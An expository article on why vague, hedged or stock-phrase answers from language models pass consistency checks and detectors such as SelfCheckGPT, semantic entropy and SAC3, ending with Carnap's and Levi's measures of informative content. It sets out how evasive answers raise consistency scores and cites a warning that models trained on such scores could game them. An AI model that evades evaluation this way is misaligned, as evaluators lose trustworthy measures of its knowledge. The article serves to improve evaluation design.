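# Vague answers and consistency checks on free-form language-model text

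## Why do vague answers pass consistency checks?

A consistency check compares a language model's answers to logically related questions, without needing the right answer to any of them. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and we can tell this before the vote. Researchers use these checks when they have no answer key, as with forecasts for distant years, contested legal judgments, and subjects the model may know more about than the people testing it.

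Consistency checks suit numbers and short fixed answers. But language models often answer in free text, where a model can avoid contradicting itself, even if it doesn't know the subject, by committing to very little. An answer is *noncommittal* if it rules out few or none of the possible answers to a question. It may qualify, generalise, report both sides or take no position, which leaves little for a second answer to contradict.

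### Checks on numerical forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general framework for testing models whose decisions people cannot grade. It needs two conditions that a human can verify, P on the inputs to a model f and Q on its outputs. Whenever P holds of some inputs, Q must hold of the correct answers, whatever those answers are. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

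P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

To be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A single counter-example proves that the model is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but doesn't show which. A model can also pass simple checks and still be wrong, which Fluri and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

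The method does find errors. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess above human level, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% in the most striking cases when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which cannot alter who is winning. For forecasts, two of their checks matter most here. The *negation check* asks for the probability of an event q and, separately, for the probability of its denial. The two must sum to one:

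f(q) + f(not q) = 1.

The violation is |f(q) − (1 − f(not q))|, which ranges from 0 to 1. The *paraphrase check* puts the same question in different words, and its violation is the largest difference between any two answers.

Fluri and colleagues ran the negation check on 175 pairs of questions and the paraphrase check on 104 questions with three rewordings each, and counted any violation above 0.2 as strong. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo produced strong violations on 52.6% of the negated pairs and 30.8% of the paraphrased questions, compared with 10.9% and 12.5% for GPT-4. Randomness in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The models are long out of date, but the measures remain in use and still have the same weakness.

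A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question has zero violation on both the negation check and the paraphrase check, even though its answers carry no information about the questions. The negation check requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The paraphrase check requires every rewording of a question to receive the same probability, and this forecaster always gives 0.5.

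In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that uninformative forecasts can pass consistency checks, and expect a wider variety of checks to be harder to satisfy. Their ten rules only partly support this expectation. A forecaster that gives 0.5 for every probability satisfies seven of them, including the rule that an event's consequence must be at least as probable as the event. It fails the product rule for conditional probabilities, f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q), because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.5. Violations of the product rule also tracked forecasting error much more closely than violations of the negation rule. On questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation with the Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.92 for the product rule and 0.60 for the negation rule. On questions built from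 news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.36. The sample of forecasters was small, as Paleka and colleagues note, so the ranking of rules may not hold elsewhere.

The same work replaced the simple gap with the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, so a higher score means more inconsistency. Under the published formula, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score nearly 0.06, although both pairs add up to 0.1 away from one. This is right for betting, where an error near certainty is more serious, but it also means that a given amount of noise raises the score least when forecasts are near 0.5.

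Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions to make them more consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without improving in any other way.

The three researchers behind the original framework have also remarked that inconsistency is easiest to show and measure where the output could plausibly vary widely. A constant answer removes that variation. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, allowing it to reply "yes", "no" or "undecided", and looked for cases where it refused bail but granted it when the criminal record was worse. They found 78 such cases, but a model that always replied "undecided" would have produced none.

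### From numbers to sentences

In free text, an undecided answer can take many forms that don't look undecided. The table gives five ways of answering the question "Does moderate coffee drinking lower the risk of heart disease?" and its negation, "Is it false that moderate coffee drinking lowers the risk of heart disease?" The 15% figure is invented.

| Kind of answer | Reply to the question | Reply to the negated question |
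|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes, by about 15% | No, it does lower the risk |
| Hedged | It may, for some people | It may not, for some people |
| Generic | Coffee affects the heart in several ways | Coffee affects the heart in several ways |
| Two-sided | Some studies find a benefit, others do not | Some studies find no benefit, others find one |
| Empty | I have no comment | I have no comment |

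A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a statement, such as "may" or "for some people". A *generic* answer need not contain a hedge. For example, "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" has none, but it fits almost anything the evidence might show.

All five pairs pass a negation check that tests whether the two replies can be true together. The committed pair would have failed if the model had answered the second question with "Yes, coffee makes no difference". A comparable slip is hard to find for the other four pairs if both replies stay as vague as they are.

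Possible worlds give a precise account of the difference. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and the content of a statement, on this account, is the set of worlds in which the statement is true. "Coffee lowers the risk by about 15%" is true in a narrow band of worlds. "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" is true in very many more, including worlds in which coffee does harm. The fewer worlds a statement leaves open, the more it commits the speaker to. (A set of worlds does not record what a statement is about, which some philosophers count against identifying content with such a set. Whether two statements can both be true depends on the worlds alone.)

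Bradley and Swartz (1979), in *An Introduction to Logic and Its Philosophy*, define the main logical relations using possible worlds. One statement implies another if the second is true in every world where the first is true. Two statements are consistent if both are true in at least one world, and inconsistent if there is no such world. Research on language models mostly uses three labels for a pair of texts. The label is *entailment* if the first text guarantees the second, *contradiction* if it rules out the second, and *neutral* if it does neither. Natural language inference (NLI) models are classifiers that assign these labels.

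"Contradiction" has a broader meaning here than in logic textbooks. Bradley and Swartz use the word only for pairs of claims that cannot both be true and cannot both be false. They call pairs that cannot both be true but can both be false "contraries". Most clashes between specific answers are between contraries. For example, "by about 15%" and "by about 30%" cannot both be right, but both may be wrong.

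### The weakening argument

Weakening a statement means replacing it with something it implies, so the new statement's set of worlds is larger and contains the original set. Let A and B be the sets of worlds for two answers, and let A′ and B′ be the sets for their weakened versions. Then A ⊆ A′ and B ⊆ B′.

1. If A and B are compatible, some world w belongs to both.
2. Then w also belongs to both A′ and B′, so A′ and B′ are compatible.

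Weakening answers can therefore remove a contradiction but never create one. A model that answers "by about 15%" to one wording of a question and "by about 30%" to another fails a paraphrase check. If it answered "it lowers the risk" both times, it would pass, although whatever produced the two different figures would still be there. The same holds for any number of answers: if they can all be true together, so can their weakened versions. A model that only made its answers vaguer could do better on a check for contradictions, but not worse.

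The extreme case is a statement that is true in every possible world, such as "coffee either lowers the risk or it does not." Bradley and Swartz observe that a necessary truth like this is consistent with everything that could be true. "I have no comment" is also consistent with anything that could be true about coffee, because it makes no claim about it.

Vague answers can pass even a strict paraphrase check that requires the two answers to be equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same worlds, rather than merely compatible. Such a check would fail a model that weakens only one of two equivalent answers, or one that switches from "It may, for some people" to "Coffee affects the heart in several ways". But a model that repeats one vague sentence for every rewording would still pass, just as the constant 0.5 does, because the check penalises only differences in meaning between answers.

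Consistency checks are easier to pass with free text than with numbers. An answer of 0.5 is a precise claim about probability, so the product rule can catch a forecaster that always gives it. "Possibly" is compatible with any probability above zero. Suppose a model answers "possibly" when asked about P, about Q given P, and about P and Q together. Many triples of numbers fit those answers and obey the product rule, such as 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the rule can't catch a model that always answers "possibly".

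### Why "may" and "may not" agree

The two hedged replies in the table can both be true, even though the second adds a "not". "It may lower the risk" is true if the evidence does not rule out a reduction, and "It may not lower the risk" is true if the evidence does not establish one. Both hold when the evidence is incomplete, as it ordinarily is for much of medicine. The opposite of "it may" is "it cannot", which negates the "may" itself.

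"Some" works the same way. Coffee can lower the risk for some people and not for others, so "some do" and "some do not" can both be true. An answer would have to say "none do" to contradict "some do". The two-sided answer makes both claims in one sentence, and reversing the question only changes their order.

In both cases the negated question prompts the model to put the "not" inside the hedge, where it doesn't contradict the original answer. A question about the hedged claim as a whole ("Is it false that coffee may lower the risk for some people?") would be a stricter test, but only of the weak claim. Listeners often take "some studies find a benefit" to suggest that not all do, and on that reading the sentence rules out more than its literal meaning does. A check that relied on such suggestions would catch more, but it would also flag pairs that do not strictly conflict.

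A hedged answer can still conflict with a firm denial. If the model answers "It may, for some people" to the question and "Correct, it lowers the risk for nobody, and the trials have ruled it out" to its negation, the replies conflict because the second explicitly rules out what the first leaves open. A bare "it does not" is strictly compatible with "it may", because coffee could be useless without anyone having established that. But a flat assertion presents the matter as settled, so most readers would see a conflict. "Some do" and "none do", by contrast, are strictly incompatible.

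A model that hedges under one wording and commits itself under another can still fail a consistency check. The weakening argument allows this, because it starts from two compatible answers or weakens two incompatible ones until they overlap. Weakening only one answer a little may leave no possible world in which both are true. Hedging therefore avoids failure reliably only when the other answer is vague as well. Extremely vague answers depend less on the other answer. "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" is compatible with "coffee does not lower the risk", and an empty answer is compatible with anything.

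### Underspecified questions and misread negations

Vagueness in an answer is different from underspecification in a question, where several precise answers are each correct. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested underspecified questions using number sequences. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3 and with 15 under another allowed rule. They asked OpenAI models for the next number in one context and the rule in another, and checked whether the rule generated the number. The two agreed in 67% of cases for the weakest model tested and 82% for GPT-4, compared with 9% to 15% for valid answers picked at random.

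A model that fails this test has given two specific answers that do not match, though each may be correct. Each answer rules out many alternatives. Bartsch and colleagues chose integers partly because consistency is hard to measure in open-ended answers, where nobody can list the possible answers or settle when two of them count as different. The coffee question has both problems. It does not specify how much coffee is moderate or whose risk is meant, so "for some people" could be a fair answer. The consistency check cannot distinguish that fair answer from an evasive one, because both have the same content.

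Misunderstanding negation is a separate fault, and it tends to appear in quite specific answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" and similar words into questions from six benchmarks and counted how often models kept their original answers. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The typical error is answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The open-source models repeated their first answer more often when they were more confident in it.

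Models seem to fail negation checks more because of how the "not" takes effect inside them than because they don't detect it. Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, but that in failed cases it weakens the original answer too little. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, likewise found that open-weight models have components that handle negation correctly, while attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts. Disabling the modules responsible greatly improved accuracy. A failed negation check may therefore mean that the model misread the question, even if its knowledge of the subject is sound.

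Vague answers also hide this fault. Suppose that two models both overlook the "not" and repeat their first reply. One has answered "Madrid", so it now contradicts itself and fails the check. The other has answered "It may, for some people". Taken as a statement about coffee, its second reply repeats the first without contradicting it, so this model passes.

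## How do entailment-based detectors score hedged and generic answers?

Two different vague answers rarely contradict each other, but they rarely mean the same thing either. An NLI model should label "It may, for some people" and "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" as neutral, for example. Some detectors count neutral pairs as agreement, others count them as disagreement, and one well-known design leaves the neutral label out of the calculation. A vague answer's score depends mostly on this choice and on whether the language model repeats the same vague words each time.

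### Averaging agreement over pairs of answers

The simplest design compares every answer with every other answer and takes the average. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, adapted it from earlier work on very short answers, which had counted two answers as agreeing only if they were the same string. For the answers y₁, …, yₙ to n paraphrases of a question, the score is

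Cons(Y) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The function f measures how much two answers agree, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The sum includes each pair in both orders, which matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. "It lowers the risk by 15%" entails "it lowers the risk", but the second doesn't entail the first. This pair scores 0.5 if f tests only whether the first answer entails the second, and 0 if f requires entailment in both directions.

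Raj and colleagues tried several versions of f, including an NLI model's entailment score, its contradiction score, a paraphrase detector, and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's representations of their words. They reworded the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and kept 3,962 paraphrases after filtering. They tested open models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on these, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on a sample of 100 questions. Three volunteers then labelled 903 pairs of answers, marking a pair consistent if the two answers meant the same thing. The volunteers agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

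These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On answers from the largest of the open models, the entailment score had a correlation of 0.70 with the volunteers' labels, compared with 0.54 for BERTScore and 0.52 for the paraphrase detector. The contradiction score had a correlation of only −0.28. (The sign is negative because a high contradiction score means low consistency.)

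The contradiction score probably did badly because the volunteers were judging sameness of meaning, and answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. GPT-3's answers averaged 42.5% for entailment and 11.3% for contradiction when the model always generated the most likely next word. If we read these as shares of a total split between entailment, contradiction and neutral, about 46% was neutral. That share counts as agreement under a contradiction score but as disagreement under an entailment score.

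Consistency had almost no relation to accuracy. The volunteers' labels had a correlation of −0.10 with each of two accuracy measures, and the entailment score had correlations of −0.25 and −0.22. Vague answers could have contributed to this, because they can agree with each other without being correct. The study can't show whether they did, since Raj and colleagues describe no step that separates noncommittal answers from committed ones. The human labels don't separate them either, because two copies of "I have no comment" mean the same thing and a volunteer following the instructions would mark them consistent.

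### Contradiction scores that drop the neutral label

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. It takes one response from a model, samples more responses to the same prompt (20 in their experiments), and compares each sentence of the first response with each of the additional responses. They reasoned that facts the model has learned will recur across responses, while invented facts will vary.

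One version of the detector uses an NLI model, which produces a raw score for each label. With z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction, the inconsistency between a sentence and a sample is

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's final score is the average over all samples. The score for the neutral label does not appear in the formula. Suppose that the classifier gives a pair of vague sentences a 90% probability of being neutral, 8% of being a contradiction and 2% of being an entailment. The formula divides 8 by 10 and returns 0.8, which looks like a serious inconsistency. If the 8% and the 2% change places, it returns 0.2. So a pair that is almost certainly neutral can score high or low, depending on how the classifier divides up a small remainder.

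Another version prompts a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence, and scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. A neutral sample does not support the sentence, so it counts against the sentence as much as a contradicting sample does.

Both versions work in one direction only, from the sample to the sentence, and this favours a vague first response. Suppose three samples put the reduction in heart disease risk from coffee at 10%, 15% and 30%. The sentence "coffee lowers the risk by 15%" conflicts with two of them. "Coffee lowers the risk" follows from all three, so it should score close to 0 in both versions. Making only the first response vague is therefore enough to avoid a high score, even though the samples disagree, because the detector never compares them with each other.

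The test data could not reveal this weakness. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, and annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences as accurate (27.0%), slightly inaccurate (33.1%) or seriously inaccurate (39.9%). The scheme had no label for vagueness, so a true but uninformative sentence counted as accurate, and a detector that passed it was scored as correct.

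### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a way to estimate how unsure a model is. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model's answer falls in group c. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these give an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Once the first two form one group, the entropy drops to 0.33.

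Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to each answer before running the NLI model, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the grouping as a greedy procedure that takes the answers one at a time, adds each to an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. A discrete version replaces the language model's probabilities with the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

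Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, applied the discrete version and the earlier study's pairwise averages to answers to paraphrased questions. They had a language model shorten each answer to one or two words before comparing them, which could change how a hedged answer scores. If "It may, for some people" becomes "Yes" one time and "Maybe" the next, the entropy reflects the shortening as much as the original answers. They also tried a prompt that made models choose among their earlier answers, with "Don't know the correct answer" as an extra option. A model that always chose that option would have an entropy of zero. Consistency and accuracy again appeared uncorrelated.

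A model that always declines to answer gives the same reply every time, so its entropy is zero. Low entropy therefore does not show that a model knows the answer, although it is usually read that way. According to Kossen and colleagues, the reasoning behind entropy-based methods is that a model that knows the answer will give the same one every time.

Small samples make this worse. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used the entropy of 100 answers as a reference and found that the discrete version tends to underestimate it with around ten answers, because the smaller sample misses some of the meanings the model would eventually produce. If a model gives a stock phrase 90% of the time and a committed answer the other 10%, five independent answers will all be the stock phrase with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about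 59%. In that case, the measured entropy is zero and any conflict among the committed answers goes undetected.

### Matching question–answer pairs

Asking the same question repeatedly can miss errors that a rewording would reveal. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a model that was repeatedly asked whether 3691 is prime. It answered "no" each time, although the false factors it gave varied. When they reworded the question in three ways, it correctly answered "yes" to all three. They conclude that agreement between repeated answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

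The SAC3 detector compares whole question–answer pairs. It generates k rewordings of the original question, collects several answers to each, and asks a language model whether each new pair is equivalent to the original pair. "Yes" scores 0 and "no" scores 1, and the average is the inconsistency score. Comparing pairs works better than comparing answers alone when a rewording reverses the question. "Yes" to "Does coffee lower the risk?" and "no" to "Is it false that coffee lowers the risk?" make the same claim, although the answers alone look opposed.

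The result for hedged answers depends on how strict the judge is. A lenient judge might treat "It may" and "It may not" as the same expression of doubt, while a strict one would score them as different because they leave different possibilities open. If the model repeats "I have no comment", even a strict judge would probably score the answers as equivalent.

SAC3 can also put the questions to a second model and compare its answers with those of the first. Among these designs, only this feature could flag a stock phrase. If the first model repeats "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" and the second answers "Yes, by about 15%", the pairs are not equivalent and the inconsistency score rises. The score would rise just as much if the first model had been specific and the second vague, so it doesn't show which one avoided the question. If both models use the same stock phrase, the comparison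 detects no inconsistency.

Zhang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer. SAC3 reached 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions, and 88.0% and 77.2% on two sets of open questions. One of the yes-or-no sets has 500 questions about prime numbers, where the right answer is always "yes" and the hallucinated answer is a prepared "no". Every answer in that set is a definite yes or no, so the high score there doesn't show how well SAC3 handles vague answers.

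### Counting the most common answer

A still simpler score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, a preprint from a small company, define it for k paraphrases as

PC@k = (number of answers equal to the most common answer) / k.

Some consistency checks have the model choose the most likely next word at every step, so that random sampling can't cause disagreement. This setting has a large effect on consistency scores. In the 2022 study by Raj and colleagues, the largest open model's entailment score fell from 27.4% to 6.6% when the model sampled its words at random.

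A model can get a high consistency score by repeating a mistake. Flouro and Chadwick asked two versions of a small model to name the largest planet. The original version gave varied answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and scored 0.2. A compressed version scored 0.6 because six of its ten answers were "the largest planet is the sun". They therefore advise reporting this score only together with accuracy. Measuring accuracy would also catch empty answers, since they match no correct answer, but it requires an answer key, which consistency checks are meant to make unnecessary.

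### Five vague answers to five paraphrases

A worked example shows how far the designs differ. A model answers five wordings of the question "Does moderate coffee drinking lower the risk of heart disease?", and all five answers are noncommittal. In one case, every answer is "Coffee affects the heart in several ways". In another, all five differ: "It may, for some people", "Coffee affects the heart in several ways", "Some studies find a benefit, others do not", "It depends on how much you drink" and "I have no comment". In a mixed case, three answers are identical, and the other two match neither those three nor each other. The table assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes.

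| Score | All identical | All different | Three identical, two different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs without a contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way entailment, averaged over pairs | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Share giving the most common answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy in nats (0 is most consistent) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.95 |

In the mixed case, five answers make 20 ordered pairs. The three identical answers account for 3 × 2 = 6 of them, and 6/20 = 0.3. The entropy comes from groups that hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers:

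−0.6 ln 0.6 − 2 × (0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95.

Five different answers give ln 5 = 1.61, the highest entropy possible for five answers. SAC3's score for rewordings would be 0 for the identical answers and 1 for the five different ones. In the mixed case, SAC3 compares the other answers with the answer to the original question, so the score would be 0.5 if that answer is one of the three identical ones and 1 if it isn't.

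Detectors that count contradictions therefore miss vague answers of every kind. Detectors that test whether answers are equivalent miss them only when the model repeats itself, which can easily happen with a stock phrase.

Committed answers can follow the same pattern as the mixed case, for example "by 15%" three times, "by 5%" once and "by 30%" once. The entailment, most-common-answer and entropy scores are then the same as in the mixed case, because they depend only on which answers match. The share of pairs without a contradiction falls from 1 to 0.3, since 14 of the 20 pairs now conflict. A contradiction count therefore ranks the evasive model above the one that gave specific answers.

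### The cost of requiring equivalence

An equivalence test handles vague answers better, but it also penalises answers that differ only in harmless detail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) shows this with the NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used for semantic entropy. In one example, two responses to a question about what mitochondria do say that they produce energy for the cells and that they provide energy to cells in the body. The model did not find entailment in both directions. It also separated two correct descriptions of mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair, one of which added "like humans and dogs".

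The more detail answers contain, the more chances they have to differ from one another. A model that mentions a different true detail in each of five answers can get the same scores as one that gives five unrelated evasions: 0 for two-way entailment and 1.61 for entropy. A model that repeats a short stock phrase avoids this problem.

Grewal and colleagues replace the yes-or-no entailment test with a measure of similarity. They turn each answer into an embedding vector and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. The two mitochondria responses score 0.974 out of a maximum of 1. On a set of real search questions answered by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the new measure accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% and 17% for semantic entropy.

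Similarity is a looser standard than equivalence, so it is a doubtful remedy for vagueness. Raj and colleagues warned in 2022 that two outputs can be similar and still inconsistent. Vague answers about the same subject share much of their vocabulary, so a similarity measure may well rate five different evasions as consistent when an entailment test would have separated them.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) still groups answers, but by their embeddings rather than by entailment. Raveendran and colleagues note that merging distinct meanings makes the entropy too low, and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. Their procedure puts all the answers in one group if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise looks for the best division into two or more groups. A stock phrase repeated word for word therefore scores zero, while rewording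 a correct answer usually adds some entropy. They also tune the grouping thresholds for each model and dataset to best separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The datasets consist mostly of short factual questions, so thresholds that work there may not suit hedged prose.

### Whether real classifiers follow the logic

The scores in the table hold only if the classifier labels vague pairs correctly. The best direct evidence on its accuracy comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who labelled 300 answers by hand and found that two-way entailment was correct in 92.7% of cases on a set of trivia questions and 95.5% on a set of questions about short passages. But such questions mostly have short, definite answers, so a classifier could do this well overall and still mislabel the few hedged answers it receives. The same caution applies to later work, because Grewal and colleagues asked their models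 to answer briefly, and Kossen and colleagues asked for either the briefest possible answer or a single short sentence.

Negation can make vague answers fail a contradiction check even when they are compatible. NLI models are known to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction, because the two often occur together in their training data. A classifier with this bias would flag "It may lower the risk" and "It may not lower the risk" as contradictory, although both can be true. Five copies of "Coffee affects the heart in several ways" would still pass, because they contain no negation.

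The other possible mistake is to overlook the hedge. If a classifier treats "coffee may lower the risk" as equivalent to "coffee lowers the risk", it will put a guarded answer and a firm one in the same group. This lowers the entropy and makes the model look more certain than it is. Either mistake could be more common in some classifiers than in others, so anyone who relies on one of these scores should first test the classifier on pairs with known relations, including "may" with "may not", "some" with "none", and a hedged claim with its unhedged version.

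### A rubric that exempts hedged alternatives

Some recent evaluations replace the NLI model with a large language model that follows written instructions, so the instructions have to specify how to treat hedges. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly. Its benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts that combine images and text, and a judge model checks each response for four faults, including logical contradiction. The judge looks for contradictions within a single response, whereas a paraphrase check compares separate responses, but the question of how to treat hedges is the same.

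To report a contradiction, the judge must identify two passages that concern the same thing under the same conditions and cannot both be true. The response must also present both as valid, without withdrawing either. The rubric exempts expressions such as "possibly", "probably", "more likely" and "cannot rule out" because they mark alternatives or different degrees of confidence. Its example is a response that dates an object to "possibly late Shang, though early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out", where Shang and Western Zhou are successive periods of ancient China.

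This rule makes sense because two hedged dates can both be possible, just as "may" and "may not" can both be true, so flagging them as a contradiction would be a logical error. It would also encourage models to assert one date more firmly than the evidence allows. Hedged answers are still checked for accuracy, because a separate judge compares each response with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues deliberately keep the two judgments separate, so a wrong answer counts as a contradiction only if the response also conflicts with itself.

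A model can avoid the contradiction label by offering every conclusion as one possibility among several. The rubric's "performative reasoning" label covers some of these responses. It applies, for instance, when a response claims support from "overall visual characteristics" without naming anything visible in the image. But the rubric exempts direct answers that present no analysis. An answer that said only "possibly late Shang, possibly later" would pass on all four labels, and only the comparison with a reference answer could count against it.

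A clear rule works only if the judge applies it well. Wang and colleagues tested candidate judges on 2,500 human-labelled responses. The language model Hy3 found 69.8% of the contradictions that annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 48.8% of the contradictions it reported. Its reports of leaked reasoning were far more accurate, with 98.7% correct. The researchers had deliberately included many cases on which earlier judges disagreed, so these figures may understate performance on ordinary text.

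The exemption is also broader than logic requires. "Possibly late Shang" and "possibly early Western Zhou" are compatible, but "probably late Shang" and "probably early Western Zhou" are not, if "probably" means more likely than not, because two mutually exclusive dates can't both have a probability above one half. Read literally, the rubric exempts a response that makes both "probably" claims. A narrower rule could exempt "possibly" and "cannot rule out" but still count incompatible uses of "probably" as a contradiction.

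## How should truth be weighed against informativeness?

Someone who wants only to avoid error should assert nothing that could be false. Sentences like "Coffee either lowers the risk or it does not" are always true but tell the reader nothing. Consistency checks can't penalise a speaker who keeps to such sentences, because they give no credit for content. Philosophers have tried to work out how much credit a true answer should get for what it rules out, and how much risk of error the extra content justifies.

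One example can illustrate all of their proposals. Suppose the question "How does moderate coffee drinking affect the risk of heart disease?" has exactly four complete answers, and a speaker gives them these invented probabilities: it lowers the risk a little (0.44), it makes no difference (0.30), it lowers the risk a lot (0.20), or it raises the risk (0.06). The speaker can also join answers with "or". "It lowers the risk a little or not at all" has a probability of 0.74, "it doesn't raise the risk" has 0.94, and an answer that leaves all four possibilities open has 1. A speaker who considered only probability would choose this last answer, even though it is uninformative.

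### Measuring content

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) measures the content of a sentence by what the sentence excludes. Its example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person falls into one of four classes, so the census has 4³ = 64 possible outcomes. "The first person is male" excludes 32 of them. "The first person is a young male and the second is a young female" excludes 60, leaving only the third person's class open.

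Each outcome receives a logical probability, which depends on the language and not on any evidence. If m(s) is the total for the outcomes in which sentence s is true, the two measures of content are

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = log₂(1 / m(s)).

With equal weights for all 64 outcomes, "the first person is male" has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1, and the longer sentence has a cont of about 0.94 and an inf of 4. A tautology scores 0 on both because it excludes nothing. Each additional independent fact of the same kind as the first raises inf by 1 but raises cont by less each time, from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because they found that no single one could satisfy all our intuitions about amounts of information.

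In the coffee example, equal weights give each complete answer a cont of 0.75. "A little or not at all" has 0.5, "it doesn't raise the risk" has 0.25, and the empty answer has 0. These figures don't depend on what the speaker believes, so "it raises the risk" has as much content as "it lowers the risk a little", even though the speaker considers the first far less likely.

A contradiction has the most content of any sentence because it excludes every outcome, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, calling such a sentence "too informative to be true". They did not require information to be true, so on their account a false sentence can be highly informative. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that information must be true, partly because this would avoid the result. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, reject that requirement.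 They argue that the result looks paradoxical only on certain assumptions, including that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing. Whoever is right about the word "information", content can't serve as a score by itself, because maximising it would reward self-contradiction, just as maximising probability rewards tautology.

### Levi's rule for rejecting answers

Around 1960, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel proposed that accepting a true statement is worth its content and that accepting a false one costs the same amount. The expected value of an answer a is then

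P(a) × cont(a) − (1 − P(a)) × cont(a).

The empty answer scores 0, and a contradiction scores −1. The most likely complete answer about coffee scores 0.44 × 0.75 − 0.56 × 0.75 = −0.09, so the speaker does better to suspend judgment than to give it. "A little or not at all" would score 0.24, but *Potential Answers* (Olsson, 2006) explains that Hempel's inquirer could only accept a complete answer or suspend judgment.

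Isaac Levi, who had independently arrived at a theory with the same restriction, removed it in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). His inquirer starts with a set of complete answers, exactly one of which is true, and may accept any of them or any disjunction of them. Accepting the disjunction of all of them amounts to suspending judgment. The expected value of accepting A is a weighted average of its probability and its content:

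E(A) = α × P(A) + (1 − α) × cont(A), where cont(A) = 1 − M(A).

M plays much the same role as Carnap's logical probability. Dividing by α and subtracting a constant leaves the ranking of answers unchanged and gives a simpler formula,

P(A) − q × M(A), where q = (1 − α) / α.

Levi calls q the inquirer's degree of boldness. Since P and M both add up across the parts of a disjunction, the inquirer can consider each complete answer separately. Keeping an answer a in the disjunction adds P(a) − q × M(a) to the total. Under Levi's rule, the inquirer therefore rejects a if P(a) is below q × M(a), and accepts the disjunction of the remaining answers.

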